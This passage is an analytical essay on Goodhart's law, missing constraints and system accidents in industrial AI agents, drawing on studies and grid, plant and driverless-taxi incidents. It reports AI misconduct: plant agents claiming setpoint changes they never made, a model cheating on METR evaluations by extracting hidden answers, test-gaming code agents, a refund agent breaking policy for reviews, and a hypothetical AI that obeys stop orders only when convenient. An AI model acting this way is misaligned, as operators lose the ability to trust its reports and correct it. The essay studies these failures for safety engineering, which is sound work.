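Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but put only the first two in the objective because those are easier to measure. Overall welfare rises at first, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

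The early rise matters for industrial plants because they often have room for improvements that do no harm. Cleaning a dirty heat exchanger, for example, saves power and also cools the chocolate better. The theorems apply once an optimiser has made all such improvements and keeps pursuing the same fixed objective. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can do better, at least in theory, by regularly revising the objective in response to the results. In the warehouse, somebody would inspect the chocolate after each degree of warming and add a limit when it began to soften. This works only if the inspections are frequent enough and the early damage is small.

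Listing every relevant attribute is not enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) builds on the same model but gives the agent all the attributes that people care about. It shows that the best state under a proxy can still be the worst by human standards. A milder version of this problem would arise in the warehouse if an engineer included spoilage in the objective but entered 0.30 euros per degree instead of 30. Above 19 °C, each degree would still save 0.80 euros and appear to cost only 0.30, so the agent would again choose 21 °C. The paper proves that such proxies are possible under certain conditions, not that engineers are likely to write one.

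### How a proxy and a goal come apart

*The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises Manheim and Garrabrant's classification of four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy is only loosely correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone and so gets some tall people who play badly. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation reaches conditions where the usual relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as happens above 19 °C. This is harder to anticipate because there is no sign of it in the ordinary range.

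*Causal* Goodhart occurs when the proxy correlates with the goal but does not cause it. A well-run plant has few alarms, but an agent that raises the alarm thresholds reduces alarms without running the plant any better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, somebody games the measure, and in an AI system that may be the agent itself.

Agents that write software provide many examples, because their work usually has to pass automatic tests to count. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) cites 2,243 recorded runs with hollow implementations, which are programs that passed the checks without doing the job. An agent told to maximise the share of code that tests cover can write tests that run every line but check nothing.

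Goodhart's law is stronger in some settings than in others. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the true goal and ξ is the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, so that huge ones are extremely rare, the law is very weak. If huge discrepancies are common enough, and more common than huge values of the goal, the states with the highest M get their scores mostly from ξ. Among those states, a higher M goes with a worse result. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak regime, where further optimisation becomes useless, from a strong one, where it does harm. An engineer therefore needs to know how large the rare discrepancies can be.

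### Three gaps

The chocolate spoiled because a constraint was missing. The full cost function leads the agent to choose 19 °C, but the company could still lose the same 60 euros an hour in two other ways.

| Gap | What happens in the warehouse | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Missing constraint | The agent minimises power alone and chooses 21 °C | Spoilage in the objective, or a limit of 19 °C |
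| False or drifting measurement | The thermometer reads two degrees low, so the room is at 21 °C when the screen shows 19 °C | A second thermometer, or a comparison with the power used |
| Situation outside experience | The company starts to store a filled chocolate that spoils above 17 °C, and the agent holds 19 °C | A rule that somebody reviews the setpoint whenever the stock changes |

The faulty thermometer is a malfunction, but the specification determines what the system does with a false reading, as with MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX.

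### A moisture sensor in a timber kiln

Sensor drift is hard to notice because a feedback loop hides it. Suppose the moisture sensor in a timber kiln slowly starts to read too wet. The controller dries the wood harder until the reading returns to its target. The screen looks normal while the timber becomes too dry and cracks.

In November 2026, the Swedish trade magazine Elektroniktidningen reported on a trial of this problem at the research institute RISE. AI agents monitored a simulated timber kiln, diagnosed faults and requested actions within fixed limits. When a moisture sensor gradually began to give false readings, none of the tested models identified the fault. The simulated timber was damaged, and no alarm went off.

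Joakim Eriksson, who built the simulator, told the magazine that the information an agent gets through its tools limits how well it can work, and the actions those tools allow determine how dangerous it is. RISE is developing ways to attach context to industrial data, such as what a sensor measures, where it sits and which values are plausible. A reading of 50 degrees may be normal in a kiln but a sign of serious trouble in a cooling system.

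RISE does not appear to have published its own account of the trial. The magazine does not name the models, give the number of runs or report how fast the sensor drifted. It also does not mention any comparison with human operators or a conventional drift detector, either of which might have missed the fault too. The trial shows that some current agents can miss a slow drift, but gives no basis for estimating how often.

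Agents do better with some other faults. In *OperAItor*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2026) simulated an acetone plant in 20 scenarios with one or more faults, such as failed pumps. Without an agent, the plant stopped in 18 of them. Agents using three of the four language models tested cut that to between five and eight when their proposals were checked before execution.

Results for the fourth and smallest model depended heavily on the check. With no check, the plant stopped in 13 scenarios. Fixed rules about which actions were admissible reduced this to seven, but using a language model as a judge raised it to 15. Vyas and Mercangöz also warn that an agent may diagnose a fault correctly and still recommend an action that brings on a shutdown sooner. Their results are probably somewhat better than a real plant would achieve, because some proposals were tested on a digital twin that exactly copied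 the simulated plant, and no real plant has an exact twin.

### Cans with holiday labels

In a much-repeated story, a drinks manufacturer's AI system did not recognise the new holiday labels on the company's cans because they were outside its experience. The system treated the labels as a sign of an error and kept ordering more cans, until the company had several hundred thousand too many.

The evidence for this is second-hand. John Bruggeman, the chief information security officer of the technology firm CBTS, told the story to CNBC, and the Romanian news site Știrile ProTV relayed it. ProTV's version doesn't include the manufacturer's name or the date, and Bruggeman does not seem to have worked for the manufacturer. The mechanism is plausible, since each new batch would carry the same labels and produce the same apparent error, but the story is an anecdote rather than a documented accident.

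Știrile ProTV relays another example that fits Goodhart's law more closely. IBM found that a customer service agent received positive reviews after approving refunds that broke company policy, and then optimised for reviews by approving more of them.

Starbucks is a better-documented but less dramatic case. The company confirmed to Fortune (2026) that it had dropped an AI tool for counting milk, syrups and other stock nine months after introducing it, following reports of inaccurate counts. The tool's problem was mainly poor recognition, which ISO would call a performance insufficiency, rather than correctly optimising a bad goal.

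### Giving an agent knowledge of its plant

If missing context causes such mistakes, supplying it should prevent some of them, and engineers already try to do this. Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) note in *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* that plants still depend heavily on operators when a fault falls outside the predefined logic. They propose agents that use knowledge specific to the plant. Until recently, nobody had measured how much such knowledge helps on real equipment.

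In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) wrote down what an agent should know about their test plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant dries and cools air for a chamber, using commercial equipment of the kind found in industrial dry rooms. Their text, about 45,000 characters long, covers how the machines affect one another, which sensors have known faults, what the safe operating ranges are, and what the operators have learned from past incidents. One lesson is that a status flag can show normal operation while the drying unit is cycling abnormally.

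They then built nine tasks from the plant's records. In five, an agent had to interpret readings on the display, such as a humidity value whose label suggested the wrong location. The other four replayed real incidents for the agent to diagnose. Each task contained a trap, the most plausible wrong conclusion. In one incident, the drying unit had stopped twice outside its schedule. The trap was to blame a fault, when the unit's automatic control had stopped it.

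The experiment tested four models with between 9 billion and about 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They avoided the trap in 60.5 per cent of trials when given only the names and units of the readings, and in 80.2 per cent when given the plant text. The 95 per cent confidence interval for this gain of about 20 percentage points is wide, from 3 to 38, mainly because the tasks differed so much.

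The average covers three groups of tasks with different results. In four tasks, the models avoided the trap every time with names alone. In the three tasks where the text stated the answer, the rate rose by 45 to 70 points. For the two incidents whose lessons the text did not contain, the rate rose by 13 points in one and fell by 3 in the other. So the agents used the answers they were given, but the rest of the text did little to help them work out the missing ones.

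Storing a lesson in the company's files was rarely enough. When the agents could search the operating journal, they used the search tool in only 4 of 80 diagnosis trials. Joo and Kim also removed two lessons from the plant text but left the journal entries available. The average score fell from 0.885 to 0.642 in one task and from 1.019 to 0.856 in the other, where bonus points allowed scores slightly above 1. The scores recovered when the researchers pasted the same journal entries into the agents' instructions.

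### Fourteen runs on the real plant

Joo and Kim next let agents change setpoints on the running plant. In eight runs the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber, and in six it was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C. The agents could change only one setpoint in each run. Every command passed through separate software that checked whether the setpoint was permitted and whether the change was small and slow enough.

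The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs succeeded within 21 minutes of the first accepted command. Both failures were temperature runs that began with an unusually warm chamber. In one, the agent issued no command for three hours. The other ended early because the agent kept requesting changes after reaching its limit.

The software refused 25 of the 61 commands it received. Fifteen were for a setpoint that the run did not allow, nine would have exceeded the limit on total change, and one was too large a step. The researchers had told the agents the goal but not which setpoint they could use, so these refusals are not evidence of defiance. Eleven of the refused commands concerned the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant's documentation advises adjusting together with the supply-air temperature. Better knowledge of the plant can therefore lead an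 agent to try to adjust more of its equipment, which is one reason to have a safety layer that does not depend on the agent.

The agents reported their actions less reliably than they controlled the plant. In at least four runs, they reported setpoint changes that they had not made. In one temperature run, the agent issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, and claimed to have confirmed the new values for four of them. Twice it noticed that the setpoint had not moved, and both times it blamed the plant. An operator who read only the agent's messages would have believed that it was working normally.

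How often this happened depended on the model. With GLM-5.2, the largest model from the replayed tasks, 24 to 68 per cent of the factual claims in a run had no support in the evidence available at that point. With GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model used only in dew-point runs, the share was 4 to 19 per cent.

The study covers one plant, nine tasks and a few runs in each setting, and many of its comparisons were exploratory. The text largely contained the answers to the tasks on which it helped most. AI models did the scoring, and one of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol, also took part in the live runs. A second AI judge mostly agreed with it, but the human check of the trap verdicts covered only seven trials, and agreement there fell just short of the threshold the researchers had set in advance. The refused commands and missing setpoint changes are firmer evidence because they come from the plant's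 log.

### Hazards outside the task

An agent can also omit a relevant fact that it has been given. In *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (June 2026), Shin tested four models on 64 invented radiology reports. Each report described a lung nodule (a small growth) and a life-threatening problem, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. The models almost always mentioned the life-threatening problem when asked to report everything important. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned that problem in only 8 per cent of cases, GPT-4o mini in 9, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 48 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53.

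The four models usually did the job they had been given, with 91 per cent of their answers containing the requested work-up. They would have scored highly on a test that checked only the work-up. When Shin told the models to report the nodule and nothing else, none of them mentioned the danger.

That last result is unsurprising, since the instruction forbade the warning. The request for a detailed work-up is more worrying because doctors ordinarily ask for such things. An agent told to reduce a plant's energy use might see signs of a failing pump and not mention them. However, Shin did not test a plant, and the effect was weaker in his 36 driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious.

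In a smaller test of a simple remedy, Shin passed 24 narrow reports from GPT-4o mini to a second model, which had to look for critical omissions. The second model recovered every dangerous finding. On 24 matched cases with no such finding, it raised three unnecessary alerts. The study has a single author and uses AI models as judges and reports built from templates, so the exact percentages may not hold for real patients.

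### A score that depends on cheating

The agents in these studies mostly lacked information or ignored it. But capable models can understand a task well and still exploit how people score it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the models in its experiments as too weak to manipulate their proxy deliberately, and warns that later models might be able to.

By June 2026, cheating by models had become a practical problem for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models. It tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the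 task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | About 11.3 hours |
| As missing data | About 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The uncertainty is large even within one method. Discarding cheating attempts gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The spread shows how far a proxy can drift from what it is supposed to measure. Passing the test is close to the same as doing the task only when the model cannot cheat.

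OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post, though METR writes that it did not change its conclusions as a result. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Software tests may offer more loopholes than a cooling system, but an agent that can change a sensor's calibration as well as a setpoint can make the reported temperature look right without cooling the chocolate.

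### Will more capable models supply the missing context?

Many of these failures seem likely to disappear as models improve. A language model already encodes the fact that chocolate melts, which no PID controller does. A good one might check what is in the warehouse before raising the temperature, or keep it at or below 19 °C without being told to.

There is evidence for this view. When Shin repeated his radiology test on newer flagship models, Claude Opus 4.8 reported the dangerous finding in 83 to 96 per cent of cases despite narrow instructions. It did so in 96 per cent even when the instructions forbade any other finding or safety warning. In the Korean study, GLM-5.2 avoided the trap in almost 98 per cent of its trials with the plant text. It was also the only model that found the removed lessons in the journal with any regularity.

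But more capable models did not reliably behave this way. GPT-5, a reasoning model, omitted the dangerous finding in every valid answer to the narrow instructions, although few of its answers to the ordinary work-up request were usable. GPT-4o did no better than the much smaller GPT-4o mini. Shin suggests that developers differ in how much weight they give to following instructions and to reporting dangers when they train their models, which would explain why a model's maker mattered more than its size. He could not test this because he did not have access to the training methods.

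The Korean results also show why general intelligence is a poor substitute for local facts. A model cannot work out from general knowledge of air conditioning that a particular humidity sensor in Daejeon reads high. The smallest model scored 0.737 with the plant text, while the largest scored 0.672 without it. Joo and Kim had predicted that larger models would gain more from the text, but found no sign of that. The comparison favours the models given the text, since it contained many of the answers, and the most capable commercial models were not tested on those tasks.

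A more capable model may be better at finding such facts when somebody has recorded them. All the models in the Korean study could use the search tool, and future models will probably use it more. A capable model might also notice that the warehouse draws less power than it should at 19 °C and suspect the thermometer. But if nobody has recorded that the new chocolate spoils above 17 °C, the agent has to ask, and somebody at the company has to know the answer.

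Knowing the context also does not guarantee that an agent acts on it. GPT-5.6 Sol almost certainly had to understand a good deal about how its test worked to find hidden answers. If training rewards an agent only for low power bills, knowing that chocolate melts gives it no reason to keep the warehouse cool. The objection is therefore strongest for common knowledge, such as the fact that food spoils, in models trained to volunteer it, and weakest for facts that only an operator knows.

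## Accidents from interactions between parts that work

An agent can also lack context because another machine has just changed the conditions it works under. Suppose the resin company has a second, larger reactor, in which the reaction makes 1,000 kW of heat and the cooling system can remove 1,250 kW. A production agent may speed up the reaction until it makes 1,200 kW, and an energy agent may slow the cooling pumps until they can remove only 1,050 kW. The engineers test each agent with the other switched off, and both pass.

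| Who acts | Heat made | Cooling available | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither agent | 1,000 kW | 1,250 kW | 250 kW |
| Production agent alone | 1,200 kW | 1,250 kW | 50 kW |
| Energy agent alone | 1,000 kW | 1,050 kW | 50 kW |
| Both agents | 1,200 kW | 1,050 kW | −150 kW |

One afternoon, orders for resin and the price of electricity both go up, and both agents act. If the tank holds five tonnes of a mixture that needs 2 kJ to warm one kilogram by one degree, the 150 kW shortfall in cooling lets the mixture warm by 0.9 °C a minute. Starting from 80 °C, it reaches the alarm at 90 °C after about 11 minutes and the safety trip at 100 °C after about 22. It would reach both sooner if the reaction sped up as the mixture warmed. This is a system accident, meaning an accident caused by interactions between parts rather than by the failure of one part.

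### Why Charles Perrow expected such accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow popularized the term in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island. He begins by observing that something is always slightly wrong in a large plant, such as a sticking valve, a missing label, or an operator who is new to the job. No budget can eliminate all these faults, and most do no harm on their own.

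Parts that work on their own can cause accidents when they are combined. Perrow called a system interactively complex when its parts can affect one another in sequences that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or quickly understand. On an assembly line, by contrast, a stoppage at one station holds up the next, and everyone can see why. Complex interactions tend to occur where one component serves several purposes, or where operators have to infer the state of the process from indirect readings. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators believed it was shut, and cooling water kept escaping.

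Complexity alone doesn't make these accidents inevitable. A university is complex, but people there usually have weeks to sort out a surprise. Perrow called a system tightly coupled when one step follows another quickly and in a fixed order, with little spare time or material and few ways to improvise. He concluded that a system that is both complex and tightly coupled will sooner or later have an accident that its operators could neither foresee nor stop in time. He called such accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, and did not claim that they are frequent.

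Perrow doubted that extra safety devices would solve this, since each device adds interactions of its own. At the Fermi reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that the designers had added as a late safety measure came loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted. He also thought that complex systems need people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled ones need strict procedures set from the centre, and that an organisation could not provide both. He therefore wanted society to give up nuclear power and nuclear weapons.

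The reactor with two agents fits much of Perrow's account. It leaves 11 minutes before the alarm, and no screen shows the margin between heat and cooling unless somebody thought to add it. But unlike the accidents Perrow describes, this one doesn't start with even a small fault in any part.

### Organisations with good records

In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at Berkeley began to study organisations that ran dangerous, complex systems with very few serious accidents, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They called these high-reliability organisations. A carrier's crew follows a strict hierarchy in routine work, but a junior sailor who sees something wrong on the deck can halt a landing. In an emergency, authority passes to whoever knows most about the problem. This directly answers Perrow's dilemma, because the same organisation is centralised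 at one moment and decentralised at the next. The researchers also found that these organisations trained constantly, used overlapping checks and rewarded people who reported their own mistakes.

Decades without an accident are compatible with Perrow's theory, because he predicted that accidents would be rare. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a series of close calls despite an apparently excellent safety record, and concluded that Perrow's theory explained them better.

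Some of these organisations also succeed by loosening the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, keep aircraft miles apart, which gives them time to correct an error. So Perrow may have been right about the danger but too pessimistic about the remedies. The remedies are expensive, though, and a company that installs AI agents to run a plant with fewer people will find it harder to staff the plant the way an aircraft carrier is staffed.

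Other critics think the theory is too vague to test. Perrow used his own judgement to place whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins objected in 1999 that Perrow had given no criteria for measuring either, which lets anyone call a plant complex after an accident. Hopkins also thought the theory applied to few real disasters, because inquiries often find that managers had ignored warnings.

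Coupling is easier to measure in a single process than in an industry. An engineer can compare the time a deviation takes to become dangerous with the time people need to notice and correct it. In the two-agent reactor, the trip acts 22 minutes after the second change, so an operator who needs 30 minutes to find the cause will be too late. Complexity is harder to measure, but engineers can at least list all the controllers that affect the same physical limit, and Leveson built her method around that kind of list.

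### Accidents as a loss of control

Leveson's accident model is called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Its main idea is that a system is safe while somebody or something keeps it within its safety constraints, and that an accident means this control was inadequate (summarised in Barrett, Bruvere et al., 2025, *STAMP/STPA informed characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*).

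The controllers include people and organisations as well as machines. A regulator controls a company, the company's managers control its engineers, and so on down to the valve that controls the cooling water. Commands pass down this structure and feedback passes up. Each controller has a control algorithm, which is its rule for choosing actions, and a process model, which represents the state of whatever it controls. If the model is wrong, a controller can follow its rule perfectly and still do something dangerous. NASA's Mars lander shut down its engines because its software had an incorrect model of where the spacecraft was.

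STAMP can explain an accident in which no part broke, whereas Perrow's explanation starts with small failures. STAMP also treats accidents as preventable in principle, and so leads to a method for finding possible accidents before they happen.

### Finding the missing constraint, step by step

The method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. Analysts begin by identifying the losses they want to prevent, here an injury or a wrecked reactor, and the hazards, which are system states that could lead to those losses. The main hazard for the two-agent reactor is that the reaction makes more heat than the cooling system removes. The safety constraint is that the cooling system must always remove at least as much heat as the reaction makes.

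Next they draw the control structure. The production agent sends commands that raise or lower H and receives output and temperature readings. The energy agent sends commands that change C and receives power and temperature readings. The operator and the engineers, who set each agent's range, are above both agents. The diagram already shows the problem, because no arrow connects the two agents and no controller is responsible for keeping C ≥ H.

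In the third step, the analysts ask how each command could be unsafe. Barrett and colleagues list four possibilities: a controller fails to give a necessary command, gives one that the situation does not call for, gives one at the wrong time, or continues one for the wrong length of time.

| Kind of unsafe control action | Production agent | Energy agent |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary command not given | Does not slow the reaction after cooling falls to 1,050 kW | Does not speed up the pumps after heat rises to 1,200 kW |
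| Command given when it should not be | Raises heat to 1,200 kW while cooling is at 1,050 kW | Cuts cooling to 1,050 kW while heat is at 1,200 kW |
| Wrong time | Raises heat before the pumps have regained speed | Restores cooling only after the mixture has begun to overheat |
| Wrong duration | Keeps heat at 1,200 kW into a period of expensive electricity | Stops raising the cooling at 1,150 kW, before it exceeds the heat |

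The last step is to work out why a controller would do any of these things. In the obvious scenario, each agent treats the other's variable as fixed. The production agent's process model has cooling fixed at 1,250 kW because that was the figure in the design documents, and the energy agent's has heat fixed at 1,000 kW.

Letting each agent read the other's current value does not fully solve this problem. Suppose both agents read the plant at 14:00. The production agent sees 1,250 kW of cooling, the energy agent sees 1,000 kW of heat, and each correctly calculates that its own change will leave 50 kW to spare. At 14:01 both make their changes, relying on readings that were accurate a minute earlier but are now out of date.

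The company could instead narrow the ranges so that even the worst combination is safe, for example by capping heat at 1,100 kW and never letting cooling fall below 1,150 kW. That keeps the 50 kW margin but halves the change each agent can make. Or it could send all requests to one program that handles them in turn and refuses any that would reduce the margin below 50 kW. The first agent to send a request then gets its full change. But both agents now depend on the program's model of the cooling system, which will overestimate the cooling available if the pipes have fouled.

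Testing the agents in pairs wouldn't always reveal the problem either. If three agents could each use up 100 kW of the 250 kW margin, every agent and every pair would pass, but all three together would exceed the margin by 50 kW. Somebody who starts from the constraint only has to compare the agents' combined 300 kW with the 250 kW margin.

STPA has limits too. It gives no probabilities, so a company cannot use it to decide which of forty unsafe actions to worry about first. Its results also depend on the drawing, so analysts who leave out the energy agent will not find the accident. Barrett and colleagues, citing Leveson, report that STPA has found hazards in conventional systems that less structured methods missed, but add that no technique can guarantee to find them all.

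### Applying safety engineering to AI

Barrett and colleagues used STPA to sort out the many things people mean by losing control of AI. They modelled a human controller supervising a process that contains an AI system, then listed how AI could weaken each part of this control loop. In one scenario, the human orders the AI to stop, and the AI obeys only when stopping does not interfere with its own goals. The researchers expect actions that are unsafe because of their timing or duration to be especially hard to prevent, since an AI system may act much faster than the person supervising it.

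The result is a set of prompts for analysts, with a worked example about an intelligence agency that monitors chats. Barrett and colleagues did not compare it with other methods and do not claim it is the best. They also left out interactions between several AI agents, so their table of causes does not cover the reactor with two agents, although ordinary STPA does.

*Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, describes three ways to use AI in the barriers that oil and gas companies maintain against fires, explosions and spills. A barrier may be a piece of equipment or a critical task that an operator performs. AI can be a barrier itself, for example by shutting down equipment. It can also monitor the condition of the technical barriers, or help operators with critical tasks such as interpreting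 a flood of alarms.

Ringstad and colleagues criticise assessments that test a model in isolation and then rely on human oversight as the last barrier. They want companies to ask what the AI does at a particular installation, and to assess staffing, training and responsibilities along with the software. They also warn that plants have plenty of data on normal operation but very little on incidents, so a model meant to spot anomalies is trained on few examples of them.

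This would fit easily into the way such companies already work, which is a considerable advantage over a new framework with hundreds of entries. It is still a proposal, because the paper contains no trial and Ringstad and colleagues say that practical tools have yet to follow. Neither the production agent nor the energy agent has any of the three roles, because both belong to ordinary operation, so a review limited to AI in the barriers would miss them. Ringstad and colleagues say that their approach could be extended to factors outside the barriers, and two agents that share a reactor are a good reason to extend it.

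### Data centres that left the grid together

Such accidents also happen in real systems, and the clearest case comes from Virginia. It involved no AI agents and did little damage, but the official analysis attributes most of the incident to an interaction between two automatic systems.

At about 7 p.m. on 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230 kV power line. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, describes the event in its *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*. Many faults on power lines are brief, so automatic equipment disconnects the line and then reconnects it to test whether the fault has gone. On this line, the equipment was set to try reconnecting three times at each end. The fault was permanent, so the attempts caused further faults, and the voltage in the area dipped six times in 82 seconds. The line's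 protection worked properly, clearing each fault within 66 milliseconds.

Data centres nearby have batteries to carry them through such dips. Many also have a control that counts the dips and, typically after three within a minute, switches the whole site to backup power until somebody reconnects it by hand. The third dip came 16 seconds after the first. Of the roughly 1,500 MW of demand that the grid lost in total, about 1,260 MW disconnected at that moment and stayed off for hours.

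In NERC's account, the arrester was the only part that broke. The reconnecting equipment, the line protection and the dip counters all worked as their owners had set them. Each setting was reasonable for its owner, since a grid company wants its line back in service and a data centre wants to avoid a flickering supply. The grid's operators had not anticipated the result. Power Magazine points out that none of the trouble on the grid appears as a problem in a data centre's own log.

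The grid coped, although frequency rose slightly and operators had to bring the voltage down. PJM, which runs the grid in that region, lists a second loss of about 1,500 MW in February 2025 and a much larger one on 22 July 2026. That morning a 230 kV line failed mechanically and its protection disconnected it correctly, yet 2,970 MW of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 MW to drop off. The local network operator put the total at about 3,800 MW, which agrees with the fall PJM measured but is slightly less than the two drops combined.

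The repetition does not fit Perrow's theory well. In 2024 the path to the accident was hidden, as he would have predicted. NERC had published it by January 2025, yet a similar and bigger event took place 18 months later. By then the problem was the lack of a rule. Data centres and similar sites are not subject to NERC's reliability standards, and PJM expects NERC to set requirements for riding through such disturbances only in 2027. The chairman of PJM's operating committee thinks the sites are "too sensitive" and disconnect too early. If he is right, their settings were a sound specification for the owners who chose them but a poor one for the grid.

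### The blackout in Spain and Portugal

The blackout of 28 April 2025, which cut power to all of mainland Spain and Portugal, was far more serious but is a less pure example. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found no single root cause.

The failure began with voltage that was too high. Voltage on a grid depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current that flows back and forth without delivering energy. Lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which raises the voltage unless generators or coils called shunt reactors absorb it. That morning, the French and Spanish operators followed their joint protocol to deal with unstable swings in the grid. This damped the swings but also reduced the load on the lines, so the voltage rose.

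Many wind and solar plants in Spain absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the power they delivered, so when they reduced their output they also absorbed less reactive power, regardless of the voltage. Staff had disconnected shunt reactors earlier, when the voltage was low, and had to reconnect them by hand. Only about 58 per cent of the reactors' capacity was connected at 12:32.

At 12:32:57, 355 MW of generation in Granada disconnected because of high voltage. Another 727 MW disconnected at 12:33:16, and 928 MW a second later. Each loss reduced the absorption of reactive power and raised the voltage for the remaining generators. By 12:33:21, the lines to France and Morocco had disconnected. The automatic defence plans started cutting off customers, a measure designed for a shortage of power. It could not stop a blackout caused by high voltage, and unloading the lines tends to raise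 the voltage further.

Much of the equipment therefore acted as it was set to, including the protocol against swings, the plants with a fixed ratio and the defence plans. The voltage rules also left little margin. According to Power Magazine, Spain let its main grid run at up to 435 kV, compared with an upper limit of 420 kV in Portugal, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. An old plant could therefore legally disconnect while the grid was still within its permitted voltage.

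Other parts did not do what they should have, as in the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. ENTSO-E reports that some conventional generators did not follow their reactive-power targets for the required 75 per cent of the time, although some may have had exemptions. Many generators also had protection settings that broke the rules or did not suit the grid's needs. Compliance would have helped, but the slides do not show that it would have prevented the blackout. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's view that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control within the Spanish system. Voltage control was a system-wide function that depended on many owners, and its ineffectiveness is close to what STAMP means by inadequate control.

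The timing supports Perrow's point about tight coupling. Twenty seconds passed between the first and last of the three large losses, which left operators no time to respond. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) calls the event the first of its kind, so they also had no precedent to follow.

### Cars waiting for permission

In the third case, which does involve AI, driverless taxis were more cautious than the situation called for. On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Some of the taxis, which belong to Waymo, stopped at the dark lights. Fortune (2025) describes cars that halted in the middle of intersections, so other drivers had to swerve around them.

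Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes a car also asks a remote worker to confirm that it may go, and waits for an answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in the early days of its service, and they had been adequate in smaller power cuts. In this larger outage, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, and the requests for confirmation came all at once.

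Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that its cars managed well for the first few hours. From about 5 p.m., the requests far exceeded their usual number, the answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Not all of these stops were at dark traffic lights, and in over 96 per cent of cases the car eventually drove on by itself.

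The delays could appear so suddenly because a backlog starts to grow once requests arrive faster than the remote staff can answer them. Suppose the staff can answer 40 requests a minute (the numbers here are invented, as Waymo has not published the real ones). At 30 requests a minute, hardly anybody waits. At 60, the backlog grows by 20 a minute, so after half an hour 600 cars are in the queue and the latest one will wait 15 minutes. The same kind of threshold exists wherever many agents need approval from a few people, including in a control room where several industrial agents act only after human approval.

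The power supply and the city's traffic lights failed, but by Waymo's account the cars worked as designed. The company told the regulator that it saw no safety or reliability issue to address in the proceeding. The city disagreed. SFCTA, the county's transport authority, reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (It also reports more than 1,500 stalled taxis, which must be the number of stops, since there were only 829 cars.) At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives declined to give the ratio of remote workers to cars. Without that ratio, nobody outside the company can tell whether the staffing was careless or whether it was reasonable but overwhelmed by an unusual afternoon.

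### The same agent at a hundred plants

The Waymo cars needed help at the same time partly because they were all running the same software during the same power cut. If a company sold one agent to many plants, those plants could also need help at the same time.

Suppose 100 plants use agents, and on any given day each agent has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake. On average one plant a day has trouble, whether or not the mistakes are related. If they are independent, the chance that ten or more plants fail on the same day is less than one in ten million. If one cause decides them all, such as a flawed update, then every plant fails together on one day in a hundred. Most real arrangements would lie somewhere between. For N plants with probability p each and a correlation ρ between any two of them, the variance of the daily number of failures is

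Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

With ρ = 0, the standard deviation is about one plant. If ρ is only 0.1, it more than triples, to 3.3, but the average error rate a vendor reports would be the same in both cases.

Simultaneous mistakes become one large failure when the plants also share something they can overload. If a hundred reactors each lose a batch on the same afternoon, the losses stay separate. But if a hundred agents react to the same price signal by switching off their machinery in the same minute, the grid has to absorb the combined drop in demand. The disturbance may then spread to plants whose agents made no mistake, much as the first wave of disconnections in Virginia set off the second.

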